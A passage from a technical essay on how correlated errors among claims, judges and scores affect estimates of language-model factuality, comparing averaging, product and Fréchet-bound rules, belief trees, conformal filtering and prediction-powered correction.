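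Making a biography longer barely reduces the standard error, which falls from 0.247 with 20 claims to 0.241 with 40 and would stay above 0.23 with any number of claims. Adding more biographies reduces it much further, if errors in one are independent of errors in another. A hundred biographies with 20 claims each give about as much information as 300 independent claims, and their combined standard error is 0.025. Averaging over more biographies does not reduce the over-confidence of 0.19.

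### Shared premises and entailment

When a biography confuses two people with the same name, many of its claims rest on the same false premise, even if none of them logically implies another. In the extreme case, where every biography is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the correlation between claims in the same biography is 1, and any number of them gives no more information than a single claim.

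Entailment, where the truth of one claim guarantees the truth of another, also creates correlation. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" entails that she was born in Poland. Suppose a model gets such a city right 76% of the time and the country right 90% of the time. Because the city is never right when the country is wrong, the correlation between the two claims is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.10}{0.24 \times 0.90}} \approx 0.59.$$

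If two claims state the same fact in different words, the correlation is 1.

Reasoning contains many logical dependencies between claims, since each step uses earlier ones. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that represents these dependencies as edges in a "deducibility graph", whose nodes are the claims. In practice, the true graph may be unavailable.

### Early errors that later claims build on

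An error can also cause later errors because a language model uses its own earlier text as input. This effect is usually called snowballing, after *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that need several steps of work, such as whether a number is prime. The models nearly always gave their answer in the first word, and when it was wrong, they then justified it. In one case, GPT-4 wrongly denied that 9677 is prime and then gave $13 \times 745$ as its factorisation. When asked about such false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%.

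An early mistake may often keep a model from correctly stating later facts that it would otherwise get right. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested this explanation on obscure facts in *From Architecture to Output*. They took 111 wrong answers from three models, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the correct one, and had the models continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and when asked directly, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases. So the early text affected the later claims, but not by keeping the models from giving correct answers they could otherwise have given.

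The evidence on how far errors spread varies by task. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* reports that when 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next item was right only about half the time. Some of this could be because hard problems produce errors throughout. To test whether earlier errors also cause later ones, the researchers altered the models' earlier output in a task that replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, for example). The right letter never depends on the previous ones, but corrupting the earlier output still made the next letter less likely to be right. This effect was larger than the improvement from correcting earlier output.

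Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that errors in the first sentence of a GPT-4o biography had almost no effect on the accuracy of the rest. They introduced errors such as changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, then had the model continue from there. Among the facts after the first sentence, 91.2% were supported, compared with 90.8% in the original biographies. This isn't surprising, since a slightly wrong birth date shouldn't affect which films the model lists. A first sentence about a different Harrison Ford might have had a much larger effect.

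Long research tasks give systems more opportunity to build on mistakes. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) links a later error to an earlier one when an automatic check finds that the earlier claim entails the later one, or when an action relies on a false premise. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of the errors that started chains of linked errors came in the early stage. These links are only potential dependencies, because nobody corrected the early errors to see whether the later ones disappeared.

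### Correlated truth and correlated scoring errors

So far we have considered correlation in whether claims are *true*. The errors in their *scores* can be correlated too. Write $\bar p$ for the average probability that the claims are true. The error of an average score then has two parts:

$$\bar S - \bar Y = (\bar S - \bar p) + (\bar p - \bar Y).$$

The first part comes from the scorer and the second from the claims.

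The previous section considered a scoring error common to all claims in every response, which never averages out, and independent errors, which do. Errors shared only by the claims in one response fall in between, because they average out over many responses but not within one. If scoring errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.5 within a response, their average over 20 claims from that response has a standard deviation of 0.072, compared with 0.022 for independent errors.

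A better scorer can reduce the first part of the error, but even exact probabilities leave the second. If biographies are either entirely right or entirely wrong, an average of 0.76 is too low by 0.24 for the right ones and too high by 0.76 for the wrong ones. Doing better would require new information, such as whether the model has the right person.

### One scorer with one set of blind spots

Scoring errors are correlated when one scorer makes the same mistake repeatedly. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied rule-based programs that mark answers to mathematics problems during training. A small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered each of 24,998 problems eight times. Marking errors on answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight verdicts gave as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

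The correlation between errors was close to 0 for answers containing a unit such as "cm", but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. A program that doesn't recognise an equivalent form of the right answer will reject it every time. But part of the correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others. If the program makes many errors on some problems and few on others, pooling all the problems produces a positive correlation even when errors within each problem are independent.

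Asking the same language model again doesn't remove its blind spots either. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge whether answers matched a reference answer, repeating each judgment ten times. They used three kinds of prompt and some randomness (a sampling temperature of 0.7), for a total of 52,500 judgments. On the part of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between two judgments of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten judgments were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones, and more judgments could not have raised that number above 2.

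Zhang and Martinez controlled for the true label when measuring these correlations, so they don't arise just because judges tend to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. At the median correlation across their tests, treating ten judgments as independent made the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.7. They also tried a standard statistical model that estimates a judge's error rates from repeated ratings and assumes independence. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers missed the value based on human labels in all 42 settings. With one added parameter for the correlation, the intervals contained that value 90% of the time on the balanced part of the benchmark.

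Using different judges helps to some extent. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) had four language models each rate 1,200 responses three times for sycophancy. About a third of the variation in the ratings was noise rather than real differences between responses. Roughly half of that noise came from differences between judges, including their different reactions to particular responses, and most of the rest came from the same judge varying its ratings of the same response. Taking several votes from one judge can therefore average away only about half of the noise.

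### Why nine judges can be worth two

Judges from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. An error was any answer that differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth

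$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes.

The majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and were right on 90.9% of them.

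Kohli tested whether better ways of combining the votes could recover the accuracy lost to correlation. He tried giving more weight to accurate judges and using a standard method that infers each judge's error rates. In four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual accuracy and the accuracy estimated for independent judges, even when given the right answers. Reweighting the votes can't reveal a mistake that all nine judges make.

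Some of these shared "errors" may be defensible answers, because people disagreed about many of the sentence pairs. But the effective number was about the same (2.0) when judges chose the better of two responses, a task where the panel was right much more often.

A panel with a low effective number can still be accurate. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check product information, such as whether a laptop stand is silver. The 21 judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but their majority matched the final labels in 95.0% of cases. This figure somewhat overstates the panel's accuracy, because original labels that the majority agreed with became final without human review. An expert inspected 400 of those cases and overturned 12 labels, none of them among the 100 cases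 in the sample on which all 21 judges had agreed.

The effective number measures how much information the votes add to one another. A panel with an effective number of 2.6 votes can still be very accurate if each judge is good, though less accurate than 21 independent judges would be.

### A threshold can reveal hidden correlation

People often turn scores into accept-or-reject decisions and count the claims that pass. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, Noonan (2026) shows that checking whether the scores are correlated can fail completely as a test for dependence.

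Noonan's counterexample uses pairs of scores, each evenly spread between 0 and 1. In half of the pairs, the two scores are equal. In the other half, they are mirror images, such as 0.95 and 0.05. The two halves cancel, so the correlation between the scores is 0. Suppose a score passes only if it is above 0.9. Equal scores pass or fail together and mirror images never both pass, so both scores pass in 5% of pairs, compared with 1% if they were independent. The correlation between one score passing and the other passing is $(0.05-0.01)/0.09 \approx 0.44$.

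A milder version occurs in real data. Noonan scored 11,873 questions about 1,204 paragraphs by how strongly a model favoured the answer "the text does not say". Scores for questions about the same paragraph were almost uncorrelated (−0.003). But whether a score was in the top 10% had a correlation of 0.064 within paragraphs, well above what random groupings produced.

The effective number therefore depends on what we want to estimate. In another of Noonan's datasets, about 1,000 rows of text drawn from whole documents gave as much information as 217 independent rows for estimating the median score, and as much as 621 for estimating the score that 95% of rows fall below. All of these correlations are between scores, so they don't show how strongly the *truth* of claims is correlated.

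### When clustering hardly matters

The design effect depends on group size as well as correlation. If each group has one member, it equals 1 whatever the correlation is. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) computed standard errors in two ways for data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. One assumed independent judgments, and the other allowed any correlation among judgments of the same prompt. The median ratio between the two was 1.000, because users rarely submit the same prompt twice, which leaves most groups with one judgment.

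In very large groups, even a tiny correlation can substantially increase the variance of an average. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares neighbouring models in the ranking on MMLU-Pro, an exam with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. The differences between two models' results had a median correlation of only 0.001 within subjects, which was enough to nearly double the variance. For one pair of models, whose difference came mainly from particular subjects, the variance was more than 30 times what it would have been if the questions were independent.

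Lee also calculated what would happen if all the Arena judgments formed a single group. Reliably detecting that people prefer one model 55% of the time takes about 1,050 independent judgments. With a correlation of 0.001 between judgments, the effective number of independent judgments can never exceed 1,000, so no amount of data would be enough.

A group of 20 is small by comparison, but its members can be much more strongly correlated. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, had about 20 responses to each prompt. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 responses gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. Each group was about as large as the set of claims in our biography, and the correlation was not far from the 0.3 we assumed.

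The correlation mattered less when the researchers compared models in *Who Gets Named*, because each model answered the same prompts and the differences between prompts largely cancelled.

### How correlated are the claims in one response?

Those measurements concern repeated ratings, panels of judges, scores, and responses to the same prompt. None gives the correlation between the truth of one claim in a response and the truth of another.

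Zhao and colleagues coded each fact in GPT-4o's biographies as 0 if they found support for it and 1 if they did not, then measured how errors at one position correlated with errors at later positions. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighbouring facts and almost zero between facts further apart. If there were no other correlations, the mean correlation over all pairs among 20 claims would be about 0.01, because only one pair in ten consists of neighbours. An average over the 20 claims would then be as informative as an average over almost 17 independent claims.

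But this calculation leaves out the differences between responses. Zhao and colleagues subtracted each biography's own error rate before computing the correlation. If some biographies were entirely right and the rest entirely wrong, the subtraction would leave only zeros, so their method would find no correlation even though the true value is 1. Their result shows that errors rarely cluster within a GPT-4o biography, but some biographies could still be much worse than others.

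*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* reports Brier scores for Llama 3 8B's biographies of 0.178 by claim and 0.033 by response, which allow a rough estimate that includes those differences. The response-level score is the mean squared error of an average of claim scores. If the claims' errors were independent and averaged zero, it would be about the claim-level score divided by the number of claims. It is only 5.4 times smaller, so averaging the claims in a biography reduced the error about as much as averaging five independent claims would. For biographies of 20 to 40 claims, this implies a correlation of about 0.15 between claims' errors.

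This estimate treats any overall bias in the scores as correlation. If the scores were 0.10 too high on average, the correlation left after removing that bias would be closer to 0.1. The estimate also comes from one small model and one way of scoring claims. Still, it measures the right quantity, the correlation that remains once the scores are known. At a correlation of 0.15, the 20 claims in our example would carry about as much information as five independent claims, with a standard error of 0.19, so the assumed correlation of 0.3 may be somewhat too high.

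Raw correlations can be higher because responses differ in difficulty. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues checked, 58% of claims were supported overall, but the share ranged from 16% to 80% depending on how well known the person was. Differences between these groups can account for a correlation of at most 0.38, and probably much less, since many people fall between the extremes. Scores that reflect how well known a person is would remove this part of the correlation.

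Anyone with checked claims from enough responses can estimate the correlation directly. First calibrate the scores and compute the difference $Y_i - S_i$ for each claim. Then compare how much these differences vary between responses and within them. If each response has $n$ checked claims, a standard estimate is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{MS_B - MS_W}{MS_B + (n-1)\,MS_W}.$$

Here $MS_W$ is the average variance within responses, and $MS_B$ is $n$ times the variance of the responses' mean differences. If all the claims in each response are right or wrong together and have the same score, $MS_W$ is 0 and the estimate is 1. If the claims are independent, $MS_W$ and $MS_B$ are about equal and the estimate is close to 0. The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of responses. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* cautions that correlations estimated from only 14 groups are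 quite uncertain, even with hundreds of questions in each group.

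## What should replace the average when a conclusion rests on several claims?

An average of calibrated scores estimates the share of claims that are true, but readers often want to know whether a conclusion that depends on those claims is true. The average is almost always too high if the conclusion needs every claim, and it tends to be too low if the claims are separate pieces of evidence for the conclusion.

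### When every claim has to be true

Suppose an editor will print the 20-claim biography only if it contains no errors. The editor needs the probability that all 20 claims are true (their conjunction). If the claims are independent, this is the product of their probabilities. At 0.76 each, that is $0.76^{20} \approx 0.004$.

For dependent claims $H_1, \dots, H_n$, each factor has to take account of the claims before it:

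$$\Pr(\text{all true}) = \Pr(H_1)\,\Pr(H_2 \mid H_1)\cdots\Pr(H_n \mid H_1,\dots,H_{n-1}).$$

In the beta-binomial model from the previous section, with a correlation ρ of 0.3, the first claim is true with probability 0.76. If it is true, the second is true with probability 0.83, and if the first 19 are all true, the last is true with probability 0.97. The probability that all 20 claims are true is the product of the 20 factors, about 0.23, which is more than 50 times the probability for independent claims.

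If we know only the individual probabilities and nothing about the dependence, we can still put limits on the answer. These are the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_{i}(1-p_i)\Big) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{all true}) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

The upper bound holds because the whole set can't be more probable than its least probable claim. The lower bound holds because the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of each claim's chance of error. For our 20 claims the bounds are 0 and 0.76, and the probability that all of them are true can equal either one. If every biography is either entirely right or entirely wrong, 76% of them have no errors. If every biography has four or five false claims, 76% of all claims can still be true, but no biography is free of errors.

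Bounds that wide are useless, but they narrow quickly when the claims are few and reliable. If five claims each have a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that all five are true is between 0.95 and 0.99, so we don't need to know how they depend on one another.

The average can't be lower than the smallest score, and the smallest score is the upper bound. So unless all the scores are equal, the average is higher than *any* possible value of the probability that every claim is true. Take 19 claims at 0.99 and one at 0.05. The average is 0.94, but the chance that all 20 are true is at most 0.05. Adding 80 more claims at 0.99 would raise the average to 0.98 and make an error more likely. (If the conclusion needs only three of the claims, we should of course multiply only those three.)

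### Two errors that can cancel

Products are very sensitive to over-confidence. A score of 0.95 is only 1.25 times the correct 0.76, but over 20 claims the ratio grows to $1.25^{20} \approx 87$. Ignoring positive dependence has the opposite effect and makes the product too low. Here is the probability that all 20 claims are true, computed four ways:

| Score used | Treated as independent | With ρ = 0.3 |
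|---|---|---|
| Raw, 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Corrected, 0.76 | 0.004 | 0.23 |

If the right answer is 0.23, correcting neither error gives 0.36, which is closer than correcting only the scores (0.004) or only the dependence (0.75). So when a product of scores does well in a test, it may be because its errors happen to offset each other.

### Confidence Reasoning Graphs

The most thorough recent test of the product rule is *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), which uses the record of a single run to estimate the probability that an agent completed its task. An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps using tools. To make the estimate, a language model starts from the claim that the agent succeeded and splits it into narrower claims meant to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient. For a bug fix, these might be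 that the reported bug is gone and that the change caused no new defects. The model then attaches steps from the record to each lowest-level claim (a "leaf") as evidence that supports it, undermines it or leaves it unverified.

The model scores each leaf claim in a separate call by stating a confidence from 0 to 100, rather than with a softmax score. The score for the whole task is the product of these confidences. In one run, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. The leaf claims about the main task scored between 0.93 and 0.96, but the product of all the leaf scores, including those about data integrity and company policy, was 0.58.

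One badly scored leaf claim can make the product far too low. In another run, the agent first tried to open a support case with a forbidden status, then corrected the status and succeeded. The graph included the mistake but not the correction, so the claim about policy scored 0.10 and the product was 0.08. A user who looks at the graph can at least see which claim lowered the product.

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 runs in which three agent models attempted tasks from SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software), EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows) and SkillsBench (long tasks with supplied instructions). They built and scored the graphs with either Qwen-3.8 27B, an open-weight model, or GPT-5.6 Sol.

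| | SWE-bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 73% | 39% | 49% |
| Mean product, Qwen | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Mean product, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| ECE of product, Qwen | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| ECE of product, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| ECE when asked directly, Qwen | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.41 |

The products were much better calibrated than the confidence Qwen gave when asked directly whether the agent had succeeded, but they were no better at separating successes from failures. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen's products had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.66 for the direct question, and the two methods were about equal on the other two benchmarks.

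Building the graph was not enough by itself. On a separate development set, showing Qwen the finished graph and asking for one overall confidence gave an ECE of 0.35, while scoring the leaves separately and multiplying the scores gave 0.10.

### Comparing rules on the same graphs

King and colleagues also combined the same leaf scores by several rules, so that any difference in the results comes from the rule. These are results for Qwen on the development set, which had 192 runs on office tasks and 187 runs on synthetic software tasks from a collection called SWE-Smith:

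| Rule | ECE, EnterpriseOps-Gym | AUROC, EnterpriseOps-Gym | ECE, SWE-Smith | AUROC, SWE-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Geometric mean of leaves | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Minimum (upper Fréchet bound) | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Lower Fréchet bound | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.55 |

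The mean was off by 0.51 on the office tasks, about what you'd expect from a rule that can give a high score even when a necessary condition fails. The product was the best calibrated of these rules on both sets, but the mean ranked the runs slightly better. Each set had fewer than 200 runs, so I wouldn't put much weight on AUROC differences of a few hundredths.

The product may have won because it is the right rule, or because over-confident scores on the leaf claims offset the error from ignoring dependence. The agents' runs can't settle this directly, since the benchmarks check only whether the whole task succeeded, not whether each leaf claim is true. But there are good reasons to suspect that the two errors partly cancelled.

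Multiplying Qwen's leaf scores on EnterpriseOps-Gym gave a mean product of 0.39, the same as the success rate, while multiplying GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for the same runs gave 0.15. If multiplying were accurate in itself, two competent scorers should have produced closer results. Ignoring positive dependence can put the mean product far below the success rate when the leaf scores aren't inflated enough to compensate, but leaf scores that are too low can do the same.

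Qwen's graphs also had a fault that should have made its products too low. Three language models judged a sample of its EnterpriseOps-Gym graphs and found that only 42% to 64% of the narrower claims were necessary for the claim above them. Each unnecessary claim multiplies the result by another number below 1. Since the average still came out right, something must have pushed it up. Over-confident leaf scores are an obvious candidate, though missing requirements would also push it up. I think multiplication was probably closer to the right rule than averaging, and the accuracy of its average with Qwen was probably partly luck.

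Much of the product's advantage also disappears if labels are available. King and colleagues fitted a temperature to each method's final score on the development set. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, this reduced the ECE of the direct question from 0.49 to 0.16 and that of the product from 0.13 to 0.07. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised the product's ECE from 0.09 to 0.13. So the product is most useful when no labels are available.

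### Why another comparison favoured the average

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, published eight months earlier, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It compared ways of combining claim scores for biographies and for answers about science and geography, and simple averaging did best overall. The geometric mean and a rank-weighted average beat it in only about a fifth of the combinations of model and scoring method. Taking the minimum lowered the correlation between the response's score and its factuality by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

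The results differ mainly because the targets differ. "Factuality" there was the share of a response's claims that were true, so a response with 19 true claims and one false one counted as 95% factual. An agent's task, however, fails if even one requirement fails. One low-scoring claim can decide whether all the claims are true, but it has little effect on the share that are true. This is clearest for the minimum, which was among the best rules for ranking the office tasks and clearly the worst for the biographies.

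The two studies also used different metrics. King and colleagues found that the mean was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.51. But a correlation, like AUROC, doesn't measure whether all the scores are too high, so averaging can do less harm than that ECE suggests when someone only needs to rank responses.

### When several claims support one conclusion

Claims can also serve as evidence for a conclusion that could be true even if one of them is false. Suppose five reports suggest that a company is about to close a factory, and each is three times as likely to appear if that is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by 3. If the odds start even, five independent reports raise them to $3^5 = 243$ to 1, a probability of 0.996. If all five repeat one press release, they count as one report, and the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75.

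Each of the five reports alone would justify a probability of 0.75, so their average is also 0.75. Averaging therefore treats all the reports as copies of one another, while multiplying the odds treats them all as independent.

The effective number of claims gives a rough estimate between these extremes. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) derives it for normally distributed measurements with equal correlations. In that case, the expected logarithm of the combined odds grows with the effective number of claims rather than the actual number. Five items with a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much evidence as 2.3 independent ones, so the odds here would be about $3^{2.3} \approx 12$ to 1.

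Multiplying odds can give the wrong answer even when the reports are independent. A probability usually includes a background expectation, and multiplying the odds from five probabilities counts that expectation five times. Suppose the conclusion had a probability of 0.60 (odds of 1.5 to 1) before anyone read the reports, and each report alone would raise it to 0.75 (3 to 1). Each report then only doubles the odds, so five independent reports give $1.5 \times 2^5 = 48$ to 1, instead of the $3^5 = 243$ to 1 that comes from multiplying their odds.

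For yes-or-no reports, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out the exact value of repetition. In their artificial worlds, a hidden fact is either true or false, and two sources each issue three reports about it. Each report is right 65% of the time. They varied the correlation between the correctness of reports from the same source, and computed how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth:

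| Correlation | Worth in independent reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The usual formula for the effective number would give 1.88 and 1.36 in the two middle rows, slightly too much but close.

A common safeguard is to tell a language model to count each source only once. As the table shows, this is exact when the reports are copies but discards information otherwise. Shao and colleagues gave four models the numbers they needed to compute the exact probability, and compared their answers with and without the instruction. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 worlds, and their mean squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 worlds, and its mean squared distance fell slightly, by 0.014. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers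 worse at low correlations and better at high ones. So whether a model follows the instruction does not reliably predict whether the instruction improves its answers.

Outside artificial worlds, nobody knows the correlation, and separate messages can share a hidden source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents that share a model family, document collection or tool may supply much less independent information than three messages suggest. In its experiments, models adopted an outside error more often when it matched a wrong answer they already found plausible. If several models share a misconception, their agreement is especially likely to persuade another model that has it too.

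### Averaging forecasts of one event

Suppose two forecasters, or two scoring methods, each give a calibrated probability for the *same* claim, based on separate information. The claim starts at even odds, and each forecaster's information indicates the correct answer 75% of the time, so each gives either 0.75 or 0.25. When both give 0.75, the odds are $3 \times 3 = 9$ to 1, so the claim is true 90% of the time, but the average is 0.75. When both give 0.25, the claim is true only 10% of the time. When they disagree, the average of 0.50 is correct.

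The average is therefore under-confident, even though both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, unless one forecast gets all the weight.

For two equally weighted forecasts the reason is short. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ be the forecasts, $\bar F$ their average and $Y$ the outcome. A calibrated forecast satisfies $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,F)=\mathrm{Var}(F)$, which means that when the forecast rises by 10 points, the event becomes 10 points more frequent, on average. For the average of the two,

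$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\bar F) - \mathrm{Var}(\bar F) = \tfrac14\,\mathrm{Var}(F_1-F_2).$$

The right-hand side is positive unless the two forecasts are always the same, so the frequency of the event changes by more than the average does. In the example, the average rises by 25 points, from 0.50 to 0.75, while the frequency rises by 40. The formula also shows that the problem grows with disagreement. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* likewise describes averages as more under-confident when forecasters are more diverse.

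This is consistent with the earlier result that averages of calibrated scores are unbiased. Over many events, the mean of these averaged forecasts still equals the share of events that happen, but high forecasts are too low and low ones too high.

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average first and recalibrate afterwards. They pass the weighted average through the cumulative distribution function $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ of a beta distribution:

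$$p = B_{\alpha,\beta}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,p_i\Big).$$

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the method from yes-or-no events to forecasts of quantities. Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ leaves the average unchanged, and larger equal values push it away from 0.5. In our example, $\alpha=\beta=3$ turns 0.75 into 0.90 and 0.25 into 0.10, almost exactly as required. In practice, the weights and both parameters have to be fitted to past events with known outcomes.

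Pushing averages outward without such data is risky because the forecasters may already be over-confident. If each of our two forecasters gave 0.90 when their own information justified only 0.75, their average would be 0.90. That would happen to be right if their information was separate. If both relied on the same information, the right answer would be 0.75, and pushing the average higher would increase the error. Scores from one language model under several prompts are probably closer to this second case, since the model's repeated judgments share so many errors.

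### Belief trees

One can specify how the claims are related instead of assuming that they are either independent or fully dependent. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this to judge a single statement. A language model generates related claims, such as parts of the statement, reasons for or against it, and corrected versions. It then does the same for those claims, which produces a tree. The score for most claims is the softmax probability of "True" against "False".

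The method treats the truth of each claim as unknown and its score as noisy evidence of that truth. It estimates how noisy the scores are from statements already labelled true or false. In one dataset, 65% of true statements scored 0.9 or more, but so did 32% of false ones. A score of 0.95 therefore favours truth by only $0.65/0.32 \approx 2$ to 1. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false before scoring, its probability of being true is now 0.67.

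The method uses the logical links between claims. If a statement splits into two parts, it is true exactly when both parts are true. If it is false, the method treats the three remaining combinations of true and false parts as equally likely. Suppose the statement and both parts score 0.95. The statement's own score gives it a probability of 0.67, and including the parts' scores raises that to 0.83. If one part scores 0.10 instead, the probability falls to 0.59.

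These relations are useful because separate scores often conflict. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did *not* apply. In 196 of 480 pairs, the model gave "no" the higher softmax probability both times. A rule for combining probabilities can't be trusted with inputs like these unless it allows for errors in them.

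Hou and colleagues' method improved the detection of false statements by 3% to 9% over earlier methods on two datasets. But it has no guarantee, and it assumes that the errors in the claims' scores are independent once we know which claims are true. A model that confuses John Hemming with someone else of the same name may give high scores to many related falsehoods, and the tree would count each score as independent evidence. The noise table also has to suit the new claims. When King and colleagues tried the method on their graphs, its ECE was 0.07 on the software tasks, better than the product's 0.11, but 0.25 on the office tasks, worse than the product's 0.13.

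### Filtering claims with a guarantee

Conformal prediction instead removes doubtful claims until the rest are error-free in, say, 90% of responses. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) adapted it to mathematical reasoning, where removing a step can leave later steps without support. They require every remaining claim to follow from the question, established facts and the claims before it.

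A language model draws a graph of which claims rely on which. Each claim gets a risk score, here based on how rarely it recurs in other sampled responses. The method removes every claim that scores above a threshold, then every claim that relies on a removed one. To set the threshold, people check a set of responses and find the lowest threshold that lets an error through in each. The method then picks a threshold strict enough to keep errors out of about 90% of the checked responses.

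With $n$ checked responses and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, the result is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(\text{the filtered response has no errors}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 99 checked responses and $\alpha=0.1$, the probability lies between 90% and 91%. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of ρ, because each response counts as one observation and the claims inside it can depend on one another in any way. It assumes that the checked and new responses are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all come at random from the same source. That assumption is enough for the lower limit, but the upper limit also requires a sound graph.

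On competition mathematics problems, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims when 90% of responses had to be error-free. Its usefulness depends on the text having a logical order. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried to draw graphs for biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles. The claims in a biography may all depend on having identified the right person, but few follow from one another. GPT-4o, which drew most of the graphs, also had trouble with long solutions.

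The probability is an average over responses, so a filter can meet it overall and still fail more often on hard questions. The guarantee also doesn't limit how much the filter removes. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, found that on one set of questions the earlier method kept 17% of the claims on average and often none. Their method checks the growing graph as the model writes and stops the model at the threshold. It can also offer the opposite guarantee, that the output includes every *true* claim with a chosen probability, but this lets in some false claims. Both guarantees assume that the calibration graphs and the new graph are independent draws from the same distribution.

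In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered claims individually, without a graph, in answers that GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B gave after searching Wikipedia. At a 95% target, only 17% to 60% of the answers kept any claims, depending on the model and the questions. This share was low partly because the calibration set was small. With 30 checked answers, a 95% target requires a threshold that excludes every unsupported claim in all 30.

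An empty answer contains no errors, so it counts as a success. When GPT-6 Luna answered Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, about 83% of its answers had no claims left. Of the other 17%, 89% were fully supported. With the empty answers included, about 98% of all answers met the standard, well above the target.

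## How can a few checked claims correct the average?

Suppose a model writes 100 biographies with 20 claims each, and the mean raw score of the 2,000 claims is 0.95. Someone checks 200 randomly chosen claims and finds that 76% are true. The checked claims also have a mean score of 0.95, so their scores are 0.19 too high on average. Subtracting 0.19 from the overall mean gives a corrected estimate of 0.76.

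Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this method its current name. With $N$ claims in total and a random set $C$ of $n$ checked ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in C} (Y_j - S_j),$$

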